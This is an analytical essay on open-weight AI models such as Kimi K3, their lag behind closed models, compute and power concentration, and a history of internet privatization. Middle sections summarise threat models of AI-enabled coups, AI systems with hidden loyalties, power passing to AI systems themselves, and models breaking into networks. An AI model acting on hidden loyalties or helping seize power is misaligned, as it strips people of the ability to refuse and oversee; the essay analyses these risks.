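Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which is building what users see on a website. In that evaluator's broader text ranking, Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less.

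The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Its design is a mixture of experts, in which most of the parameters sit in separate groups, called experts, and the model picks a few groups for each token. K3 has 896 of these groups and picks 16, so it uses only 104 billion parameters at a time, or about 4% of the total. This saves calculation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be ready. Each parameter takes up 4 bits, so the whole model needs

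2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. The published files are slightly larger, at about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about a fiftieth of that. The smallest practical setup is eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving customers, according to Thunder Compute, which rents out chips.

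A business that rented 64 accelerators at $4 an hour each would pay about $2.2 million a year, before hiring staff to run them. Access to K3 over the internet costs $15 per million tokens of output, according to LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out*. At that price, $2.2 million would buy about 150 billion tokens, or 150 million answers of 1,000 tokens, ignoring the smaller charge for input. A business that needs fewer tokens than that a year saves money by paying a host, although one with secrets to protect may run its own copy anyway.

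So K3 is free to download, but mainly governments, cloud companies and large businesses can run it. They also have to accept Moonshot's own licence. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, describes it as a modified MIT licence, a standard licence that lets people do almost anything with a program. LLM Gateway advises companies to read Moonshot's licence before hosting the model commercially.

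People with less hardware can run smaller models, but these are weaker. Mozilla reported that in September 2026 the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on Artificial Analysis's main index. The best open model that fit on a single server trailed the leader by ten points, and the best that fit on a single chip by 23. But open models that run on ordinary machines are improving. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less before.

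### When a four-month gap matters

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If open models lag closed models by four months, and the hours of a skilled person's work that models can do double every four months, then closed models can do twice as much as open ones, or 12 hours of work when open models can do six. Mozilla uses a lag of 4.4 months and the slower doubling time of 5.5 months, which lowers the factor to 1.74 and means open models can do about seven hours of work when closed models can do 12.

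When progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months can mean a larger gap. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guesses that K3 was about six months behind, and at least four. That is a shorter lag than earlier open models had, but thezvi adds that "the months are denser now".

For routine work, the gap between open and closed models hardly matters. A company that wants its invoices sorted gains little from a model that can also write a compiler. It can use a closed model until an open one is good enough, then switch if switching is cheap. Much valuable work may soon count as routine. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion.

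The gap matters more when the reward depends on being ahead of someone else. On a test of professional work called GDPval-AA, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points, according to Mozilla. The test uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. A lead of 92 points gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

so judges should prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Someone who needs an adequate report may not care. But if two consultancies compete for a single contract and the client picks the better proposal, the one with the weaker model loses more often than not and gets nothing for coming close.

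An average lag of about three months on a general index can coincide with complete failure at the hardest part of a particular job, such as hacking. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest closed models achieved this in 20 of 41 cases on average. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5. These results are preliminary, and the testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models.

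AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities spread without safeguards. The lag helps only if they finish in time. Attackers don't need the best model to break into computers that haven't been updated. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

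Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

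Leading open models were still two to six months behind at release in late 2026, as they had been in 2024. The gap hasn't widened so far, although a small lead in AI research could produce a larger one, as Korinek and Vipra feared.

### Who uses open models, and who pays

Wheeler cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Tom's Hardware reports the same 96% from the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and says it covers sales through the OpenRouter marketplace between May and September 2025. The figure therefore describes mostly programmers before K3, and leaves out companies that run open models on their own machines.

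Usage on OpenRouter has changed a lot since then. Open models accounted for nearly a third of its tokens by late 2025, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most tokens were open, and Chinese companies had built seven of them. That month, an open model also received the most requests for the first time.

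Revenue may have shifted much less than usage. If closed models still earned six times as much per unit of usage, and open models had half the usage, open models would take 1/(1 + 6), or 14%, of the revenue. A low revenue share partly reflects customers' savings, but it is a problem for the developers who have to pay for the next open model.

Wheeler attributes closed models' share to lock-in, but a survey of about 1,400 developers in Mozilla's report points to practical difficulties too. In the survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models reached production (use in a finished product) 12 percentage points less often. When asked what made open models hard to use, 27% named the cost of infrastructure, 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance, and only 17% named poor performance. Most of these difficulties involve services that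 a closed supplier includes in its price, and that a cloud company can also supply by hosting the open model.

Large businesses lean further towards closed models. Business Standard reports that 73% of them had adopted closed models and 57% open ones. Tom's Hardware quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, as saying that companies decide task by task whether to pay for a closed model. If so, a company can depend on Anthropic for its hardest work and on no particular developer for the rest.

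### Sponsors, chips and withheld models

Volunteers wrote much of the early free software, but they can't train a model like K3. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026), an opinion article, points out that the strongest open models come from well-funded companies. DeepSeek reportedly raised more than $7 billion and Moonshot about $2 billion. Their investors will presumably want a return, and a free model earns one only indirectly, for example by attracting customers to the developer's paid service or by weakening a rival.

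Companies can change their minds about releasing open weights. Meta's Llama did more than any other model to start the open movement, but Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, is available only as a service, according to Epoch AI's data. So are some of Alibaba's strongest Qwen models. Mozilla reports that a major American developer returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. That left the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind the best Chinese one in December, by Raschka's measure.

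If every sponsor stopped releasing weights, people would keep the models they had already downloaded. But open models would fall another year behind the frontier every year, and would soon be useful only for routine work. The dispersal of control at the frontier therefore depends on whether perhaps half a dozen companies, most of them in one country, keep releasing weights.

Open models also depend on chips. If they matched closed models, capable models would no longer be scarce, and the advantage would go to whoever could run the most copies or run each copy for longest. At the recommended installation size for K3, a university with 64 accelerators could run one installation, while someone with 100,000 could run over 1,500. By this argument, open weights shift power from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to the chip and cloud industries, which are more concentrated.

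The argument is sound but incomplete, because users of closed models need those chips too. They need the consent of both the model's developer and whoever runs the computers, while K3's users need only a willing host and can switch to another offering the identical model if one refuses or raises its prices. Open weights therefore remove one point of control without creating a new one, even if those who own the computers end up with a larger share of the profits. The chips may also come from more than one country. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

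Being able to choose a host gives customers of an open model some protection from price increases. DeepSeek raised its list price for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, according to Mozilla. Its customers could look for a cheaper host of the same model, whereas customers of a closed model would have had to pay the higher price or change models. However, no host can charge less than its chips cost for long.

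Developers don't always sell their most capable closed models to the public. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in critical industries because of its hacking ability, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured*. Such restrictions mean that open models are further behind the best closed model than behind the best one the public can use. They also let a developer choose which companies use its best model first. Open models can't change that choice, but they set a minimum level of capability that everyone else can use without permission. AISI counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and warned that the lag it had measured between open and closed models doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat that jump.

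### Open weights compared with open protocols

Publishing a model's weights, like CERN's decision to give away the web's software, cannot be undone. AISI notes that once people have copies, the developer can no longer monitor use, withdraw the model or stop anyone from removing its safeguards. This also protects honest users, because nobody can withdraw an open model from a company that runs its own copy. When Anthropic retired two Claude models, by contrast, every application built on them had to move to another model or stop working, as AI Central describes.

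But a downloaded copy doesn't change. If the frontier advances 14 to 15 points a year, a model that started level with it would, after seven months, trail by as much as the best open models did on average in early 2026. A web page written in 1993 still opens in a modern browser because the maintainers of the web's standards have kept new versions compatible with old ones. An old model will also still run, but competing models will have improved.

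Users can adapt an open model by training it further, but they can't easily produce its successor. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full description of training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software. Anyone can read an internet protocol, write a new program that follows it and propose changes to the next version, but outsiders who want a better version of K3 mostly have to wait for Moonshot to release one.

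The largest difference between an open protocol and an open model is that a protocol connects people, as email does across rival companies' servers. Two businesses that download K3 gain no connection to each other. Open weights give many separate users a capability, but one company could still own the network through which those users' agents might someday trade or communicate.

The closest thing AI models have to a shared standard is the set of commands that programs use to call them. Moonshot AI made K3's service compatible with the commands for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so programmers can switch from those models to K3 with few changes to their code. But the two American companies designed the commands for their own products and can change them without asking anyone else.

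## What changes if AI is a capability and not a medium

Open models don't connect their users to each other, but most of the internet's dominant companies run services that do. These services are media, meaning they stand between people who want to reach each other, and their owners get power by deciding who reaches whom. Google ranks the pages a searcher sees, Facebook picks the posts in a user's feed, and Amazon chooses which sellers to show first.

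A medium's owner depends on people using it. When members left MySpace, its owner kept the servers and the software but lost most of the influence. The owner of a capability can get something done even if nobody else takes part. A company whose model can find flaws in software doesn't need an audience to break into a rival's network, and a company whose model can do research can benefit from the results without selling anything. Both still need chips, electricity and data centre staff, but they depend on far fewer people than a social network does.

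Users could, at least in principle, take away internet companies' power by leaving. If AI gives its owners power that doesn't depend on users, the internet's history could be a poor guide to AI, even if the market shares end up similar.

### Power without cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this idea to the seizure of governments in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who take over a country by force have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, and the coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did these people's jobs could remove that check, especially if developers had trained the systems to obey one leader or given them hidden loyalties. A small group with exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, planning or designing weapons would also have an advantage over anyone who resisted.

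For this argument to hold, AI must replace people in the work of taking and holding power, but it need not change most of the economy. That work includes using physical force, so software that plans and hacks well may not be enough unless the army already relies on autonomous weapons.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) are unsure whether AI would make coups easier overall. Fewer soldiers would have to agree to an attack, which would help plotters. But a government could build permissions into its weapons' software, which might give it tighter control than custom and discipline do now.

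Drago and Laine are mainly concerned with where governments get their money. States build schools, courts and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax, and partly because citizens can threaten a government's hold on power. Rentier states, which live mainly off oil or minerals, have less reason to invest in their people, and many of them remain poor. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect on rich countries, because governments could tax AI companies instead of workers. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue, while oil brings in about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They suggest watching for the share from company taxes in rich countries to rise toward those levels.

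Their premise is that AI can do the great majority of paid work better, faster or cheaper than people, so that most human labour has almost no market value. This is a much stronger premise than a coup scenario requires.

The record of rentier states is mixed, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend more on their people when they feel more threatened. If so, Oman is not a very reassuring exception, because AI might also help rulers suppress revolts, which would give them less reason to be generous.

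Norway is a better counterexample. It had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Many countries that adopt AI will also start out as democracies. But Norwegians kept their jobs, and most of the state's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state barely needs its citizens' work.

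Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, states and cultures serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them could function without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Even a dictator relies on his police, so he can't mistreat their families too badly. If machines take over these roles, that dependence disappears, and Kulveit and colleagues expect voting and consumer choice to weaken as well.

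If machines become more competitive than people in almost every social role, including artist and companion, decisions could shift from people to machines without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on them may fall behind its rivals.

Neither this argument nor Drago and Laine's depends on a monopoly. A state that taxed fifty competing AI companies could need its citizens' labour as little as a state that taxed one. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that power could pass to AI systems themselves rather than to a few owners. Goldstein and Salib expect AI companies to keep competing, but competition would not be enough to prevent either outcome, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account it could make both happen sooner.

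*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose influence. This is a fair criticism, because people who still have some influence can slow that progress. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Workers who lost their wages would also buy less from the companies that replaced them.

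### AI as a social technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, describe large models as a new way for people to use information that other people have gathered, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They reject the idea that the models are intelligent agents in the making. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

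If Farrell and colleagues are right, the internet precedent fits AI quite well. New ways of distributing information have always set its producers against its distributors, because each side wants to pay little for the other's contribution. Writers had this conflict with publishers, and local newspapers have had it with the internet. Farrell and colleagues warn that centralised ownership of large models could let the owners keep the gains at everyone else's expense.

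"Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies", published in March 2025, argued that machines with an agent's abilities are possible in principle, but that existing systems were very far from having them. Since then, AI models have broken into Hugging Face and turned known browser flaws into working attacks. A model might do such things without understanding truth or having goals of its own, so these events don't refute the paper's account of what a model is. But the victim of an attack suffers the same damage either way, and a model built entirely from other people's writing can still give its owner a capability.

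*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) develops the comparison with bureaucracy. Large societies depend on simplified descriptions, such as prices, census categories and official statistics, that leave out most of the detail. Language models are simplified descriptions of huge collections of text. Their developers train them to do well on average, so they tend to do worse on rare or new situations, sometimes without any sign of error. A government that ruled through such models would probably misjudge unusual people and unexpected events.

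Bureaucracy, however, is a social technology that can do harm. A tax office is a medium in that it processes information, and a capability in that it lets a ruler take people's money. Its staff can delay, leak or refuse, which has limited what rulers can do with it. So calling AI a social technology doesn't settle the argument with Davidson and his colleagues, which depends on whether an AI system still needs people inside it who can refuse.

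In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Adoption goes only as fast as organisations, habits and laws change, and people decide along the way what a system may access. Even a very capable model has little power over a bank if it has no access to the bank's systems. *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes a debate in which people often contrast Narayanan and Kapoor's paper with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI advances very quickly.

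The economic data so far support them. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Slow adoption is a strong objection to the arguments of Drago and Laine and of Kulveit and colleagues, which depend on most employers replacing most of their workers. It is a much weaker objection to concerns about uses of AI that don't require anyone else's consent. Attackers can use AI to hack people who haven't adopted it, and an AI developer can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as training ends. Coups fall in between, because armed forces would have to adopt AI before anyone could turn it against the government.

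### Whether a research lead compounds

Facebook's lead grew through its network effect. An AI developer could extend its lead without any customers if, as Korinek and Vipra feared, its best model helps it build the next one faster.

The developers now do much of their work with AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers each merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

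All these figures come from the companies themselves. Producing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, and a share can grow 100-fold and still be small if it started near zero. The models' abilities are also uneven. In developers' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but rarely managed complex debugging.

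The results of the research have changed less than the way people do it. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising at a steady rate, without the sudden acceleration that a powerful feedback loop would produce. Developers' budgets have also grown enormously, so some of that progress came from spending more.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, work out how strong the loop would have to be. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models speed up the search for better algorithms. Working against this, improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. They call progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. The condition is

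r × e × k > 1

where r is the return to research, e is how much research effort rises with each point on the Epoch index, and k is how many points better algorithms add.

They estimate that algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also tripled each year. The two rates are equal, so r is 1. Their estimate of k is 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. Progress has needed research effort to triple every year, and better models can supply that increase by themselves only if e is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each point would then have to make research at least about 15% more productive.

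To see how close developers are, Cunningham and colleagues take a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly found any benefit from AI. That gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, well below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and helping researchers work faster doesn't give them more chips for their experiments. Technical workers in another survey reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would give only 2% to 4% per point.

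But the result depends heavily on uncertain numbers. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. One recent estimate is also that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. With research effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues say that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but seems to be getting stronger. The claim that it is not yet self-sustaining seems less certain than their headline numbers suggest.

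A self-sustaining loop also doesn't necessarily lengthen the leader's lead. Suppose two developers have equal staff and chips, and one is six months behind. In this model, the follower goes through the same stages six months later, so the lag stays constant. But as with open models, the same six months means a larger gap when progress is faster. With algorithms tripling in efficiency every year, the leader's are 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's. If they tripled every two months, the leader's would be 27 times as efficient. Faster progress could therefore turn small gaps in skill into large gaps in power, as Cunningham and colleagues warn.

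Real developers have unequal resources and don't work in isolation. A leader with more chips could increase the lag, while a follower could shorten it by hiring the leader's staff or training on its model's answers. A leader could keep followers from training on a model's answers by using the model only internally, but would give up the revenue from selling access. Investors might cover that lost revenue for a while, since Cunningham and colleagues find that investors, rather than customers, already pay for most of what AI developers spend.

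The loop could also run into bottlenecks. Suppose training requires two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that one by 90% reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million. Another 90% cut saves only $4.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this, where progress speeds up and then stalls. If the bottleneck is chips for experiments, a research lead will be worth most to whoever controls the most compute, and the AI industry is more concentrated in compute than in models.

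They also think a spurt is most likely in work that software can check, such as coding and mathematics. A company could pull far ahead in designing algorithms but gain little in negotiating, governing or fighting. Hacking is a partial exception because a program can test whether an attack worked. An early research lead might therefore become a security lead before it mattered much elsewhere.

By late 2026 there was no public sign that any company's lead was compounding. The top model still changed every couple of months, and open models had not fallen further behind. But these comparisons cover only models that developers have released or let others test, so they could miss a lead that a company kept private.

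### When one product is both

AI assistants are media too, because they choose which facts, products and opinions to put in an answer. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to rely increasingly on AI to select, explain and personalise their news and entertainment, and think refusing to use it could become as impractical as going to court without a lawyer. But they give no measurements of how far this has gone, and many people still get their news in other ways.

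An agent that shops for someone can combine the two kinds of power. It decides which sellers reach the customer, as Amazon does, and it also makes the purchase. The customer may never see the sellers it rejected. If the agent's owner also sold goods, the agent could favour those goods, as critics accuse platforms of doing, and the customer would see fewer signs of it.

The two powers can also support each other. Income from a popular assistant pays for the chips that a capability needs. A company fighting a proposed law could have its models draft thousands of legal arguments while its assistant influenced what voters heard about it. Komaitis's fear that AI will weaken people's ability to dissent is mostly about that kind of influence, and it would be more serious if the same company could also produce legal arguments on that scale.

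But being a medium also makes a company more dependent on people. Users who notice an assistant favouring its owner can switch to a rival, as many have done for smaller reasons. As long as the company needs their money to train its next model, losing them would also weaken its capabilities. This check on the company is weaker if most of its money comes from investors, a few large businesses or a government, and it would almost disappear if the company could earn enough from work done by its models.

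### What market share leaves out

Forecasts based on the internet's consolidation are usually about how sales or users will divide among companies. They are still useful for assistants, cloud computing and other services that people buy, but much less useful for understanding the power a developer gets from using its own models.

Market share can hide a lead in capability. If five developers each have 20% of the market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2,000 whether their best models are equally capable or one developer is far ahead and keeping its best model private. For example, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so the model's early sales were a poor measure of what it could do. Market share can also overstate capability. A company might dominate chatbots for casual conversation but have nothing that could threaten a government or speed up research.

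The arguments about coups, taxes and research leads suggest measuring other things:

- how much compute a developer uses for its own agents
- how far its best internal model is ahead of the best one its rivals can use
- how many people would have to cooperate, and could refuse, before anyone used the system to do serious harm

Outsiders can't easily measure any of these. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what developers spend running models for their own research, and ask companies to publish it. The number of people who could refuse depends on internal rules and who holds the passwords, which a company can change without its customers noticing. A government agency that ran its own models could also rank high on the first two measures with no market share.

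## How the internet passed from the US government into private hands

The US government paid for the networks that became the internet and set the rules for using them until the mid-1990s. It then left the main routes to private companies, with few conditions. People still disagree about whether this opened the market or gave it to a few carriers.

### From a defence project to a research network

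In 1969 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) started ARPANET, an experimental network linking computers of different types. Accounts of its purpose differ. *NSFNET*, the final report of the Michigan university consortium Merit, says the network was designed to keep communications working during a nuclear attack. Kesan and Shah's *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* says ARPA wanted its contractors to be able to communicate despite using different machines. *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet*, by the historian Janet Abbate, gives both research and military motives.

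Few researchers could use ARPANET. In 1979 only 15 of its 61 sites were at university computer science departments, and the country had 120 such departments. In 1983 the Defense Department moved its operational traffic to a separate network, MILNET, and left ARPANET to researchers. That year ARPANET also adopted TCP/IP, the protocols the internet still uses.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds research, then built a larger network called NSFNET. Dennis Jennings, hired by the NSF in 1985, made three design decisions. NSFNET would serve researchers in general, not only supercomputer users. A national backbone, the main long-distance network, would link regional networks, which would link campuses. And NSFNET would use TCP/IP, the only suitable protocol that no company owned, so anyone could later build a compatible network.

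The first backbone opened in 1986 and was soon overloaded, so the NSF invited bids to run a faster one. It rejected three of the six bids on technical grounds. The others were for $40 million, $25 million and $14 million, and the NSF chose the cheapest, from Merit, IBM and the telephone company MCI. IBM, MCI and the state of Michigan had promised about $20 million in discounts, equipment and other support. IBM wanted experience with TCP/IP, which most campus networks used, and MCI wanted to learn to carry data as well as calls.

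### How companies got around the ban on business traffic

The NSF allowed traffic on its backbone, NSFNET, only if it supported research and education. The legal database Lexis could serve law students over NSFNET, for example, but not Apple's legal department. The NSF relied on users to police themselves, and many broke the rule by sending personal email.

The government made its first exception in 1988, when Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, persuaded it to let MCI's commercial email service connect as an experiment. He argued that researchers would benefit if they could reach more people. CompuServe and Sprint soon got similar permission.

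The ban also helped create a private market, as the NSF had expected. Businesses that couldn't use the backbone would pay for another one. The NSF encouraged the regional networks to find commercial customers too, because the extra revenue would lower costs for everyone. In 1989 two founders of New York's nonprofit regional network started a company, PSI, to sell connections. In 1991 PSI and two other providers, CERFnet and UUNET, agreed to exchange traffic at a site of their own, the Commercial Internet Exchange. Their customers could then reach one another without using NSFNET.

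NSFNET's operators wanted this business too. In September 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI set up a nonprofit company, Advanced Network Services (ANS), to run the backbone. The NSF let ANS connect commercial customers over the same physical lines, but didn't announce this for about a year. PSI's chief executive compared the arrangement to "giving a federal park to K-mart". ANS claimed to contribute twice as much to the backbone as the NSF did. Gordon Cook, an independent reporter, went through ANS's tax documents and found that it had contributed at most 4% more than the government, and on a stricter reading had made a profit.

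ANS at first refused to join the commercial exchange on the standard terms. It connected provisionally in June 1992, three months after a congressional hearing on the complaints, and its for-profit subsidiary formally joined in February 1994. In late 1992, Congress allowed commercial traffic on NSFNET as long as the traffic made the network more useful for research and education.

### Closing the backbone

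If the NSF had simply withdrawn, ANS would have kept a large advantage. Kesan and Shah explain why using the example of a city with two unconnected telephone companies. If one has 90% of the customers, almost everyone will choose it, because its customers can call nine times as many people. If the two networks connect, customers of either can call everyone, so the smaller company can compete.

The NSF therefore planned for several commercial backbones that would exchange traffic at public sites called network access points. It published the plan in November 1991, and in February 1994 chose Sprint, MFS, Ameritech and Pacific Bell to run the first four sites. The regional networks then had to buy their long-distance connections from commercial carriers. Merit shut down the NSFNET backbone on 30 April 1995, according to Tech Insider's *Merit Retires NSFNET Backbone Service*. By then the backbone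 connected more than 50,000 networks, up from 217 in July 1988.

The NSF stopped buying network service for everyone and left customers to buy their own, which scholars of privatization call load shedding. Unlike a government selling a state telephone company, the NSF had no national cable system to sell, because the service it had bought ran over MCI's lines. The companies gained the customers, the traffic and the power to decide who could connect and on what terms.

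### What the government spent

The NSFNET programme cost over $200 million, according to Kesan and Shah. That is only about twice what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4, before adjusting for inflation. State governments, public universities and other federal programmes probably spent more than $2 billion on networking connected with NSFNET. Neither figure includes spending on ARPANET.

The NSF's share was therefore perhaps a tenth of the public cost. Eric Hood reported an even larger ratio at the March 1992 hearing recorded in *Management of NSF Network* (Habermann, Hood and colleagues, 1992). WESTnet, a regional network, estimated that every federal dollar brought in $31 of state and local money. If that had been typical, $200 million of federal money would have brought in over $6 billion. Hood represented the regional networks, which wanted Congress to keep funding the programme.

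### Why officials let go

The armed forces had used their own network since 1983, so a research network probably didn't look like a military asset. The NSF's redesign of the network for commercial use supports this reading. A 1991 law required the planned national research network to respect existing rules on copyright and national security, but Kesan and Shah found that the NSF never reconsidered security during the redesign.

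Most users were at universities and laboratories. In 1992 NSFNET connected about 630 colleges and universities, and the institutions it reached did more than 90% of federally sponsored research. The internet had an estimated 5 million users worldwide. Nico Habermann of the NSF told Congress that the government's programme was mainly for research and education. Although the NSF was leaving the backbone business, he still wanted it to develop faster networks and help schools and remote places connect.

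According to Technics History's *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), Congress moved too slowly to keep up with NSFNET, so the NSF set the terms of privatization itself between 1988 and 1993. Stephen Wolff, who ran the NSF's networking division, wanted the agency to create enough demand to start a market and then stop competing with private companies.

Companies were ready to take over, and both political parties wanted them to. In 1989, Senator Al Gore introduced a bill calling for the government to phase out its network once commercial networks could meet researchers' needs. Gore and the first Bush administration disagreed mainly about who should pay at the start. In December 1992, shortly before he became vice-president, Gore said that the private sector would build and pay for "information highways". On that day and the next, four telephone companies gave the Democratic Party a total of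 $120,000. Gore had already supported eventual privatization for years, so the donations can't explain much of the policy.

Few people argued for public ownership. In Kesan and Shah's account, the closest thing to opposition was Senator Daniel Inouye's failed proposal to reserve part of the network's capacity for noncommercial use. Abbate's *Privatizing the Internet* (2010) describes more disagreement, with the NSF having to balance the demands of scientists who wanted a purely academic network, politicians who wanted a broader one for research and education, and companies that wanted to sell connections. Both accounts can be right, because people who agreed that companies would eventually own the network could still disagree about the timing and about whom it should serve.

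### The 1997 framework and domain names

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. It said that private companies should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online business, and that any necessary rules should be simple and predictable. The backbone was already private, so the framework mostly extended an existing policy to the businesses that used the network.

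The same day, President Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatize the domain name system, which turns names such as yahoo.com into numerical addresses. In 1993 the NSF had hired Network Solutions to run the system, and from 1995 it let the company charge for registrations. A buyer had paid $3.9 million for Network Solutions earlier in 1995. In March 2000 the internet company VeriSign agreed to buy it for $21 billion. Kesan and Shah attribute the increase to a government-granted monopoly, although the price also reflects the dot-com boom, which peaked that month.

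In October 1998 a new nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), began taking over the domain name system. The Commerce Department kept the final say over changes to the root, the master list of endings such as ".com", until its contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. This handover took 18 years, whereas NSFNET closed three and a half years after the NSF's plan for competing backbones. The internet can have many backbones but needs one agreed root, so the government couldn't rely on competition to restrain whoever controlled the root.

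### What privatization did to concentration

In *How the Internet Became Commercial*, Greenstein (2016) credits entrepreneurs from outside the established industry with many of the important innovations. Milton Mueller, reviewing the book in the libertarian magazine Reason, says privatization replaced one government contractor with several competing companies and opened a fairly closed network to business. The thousands of small access providers that Downes and Greenstein mapped in the late 1990s fit this account.

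Ben Tarnoff argues instead, in *Internet for the People*, that privatization handed a public network to a few carriers. Autonomy's *The Actually Existing Internet* (2024) makes a similar criticism, adding that the Clinton administration treated the overloaded backbone as a further reason to privatize. But the NSF had published its plan to privatize the backbone more than a year before Clinton took office.

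The best evidence for the critics comes from Kesan and Shah, who accept that privatization was right but object to how the government did it. By 2000, five carriers controlled 80% of the backbone. The NSF had created public access points where networks could connect, but it didn't set minimum performance standards or require carriers to offer fair terms. The access points became congested. Sprint's backbone ran at 2.5 billion bits per second, while the fastest connection at the access point it managed ran at 45 million, about 55 times slower.

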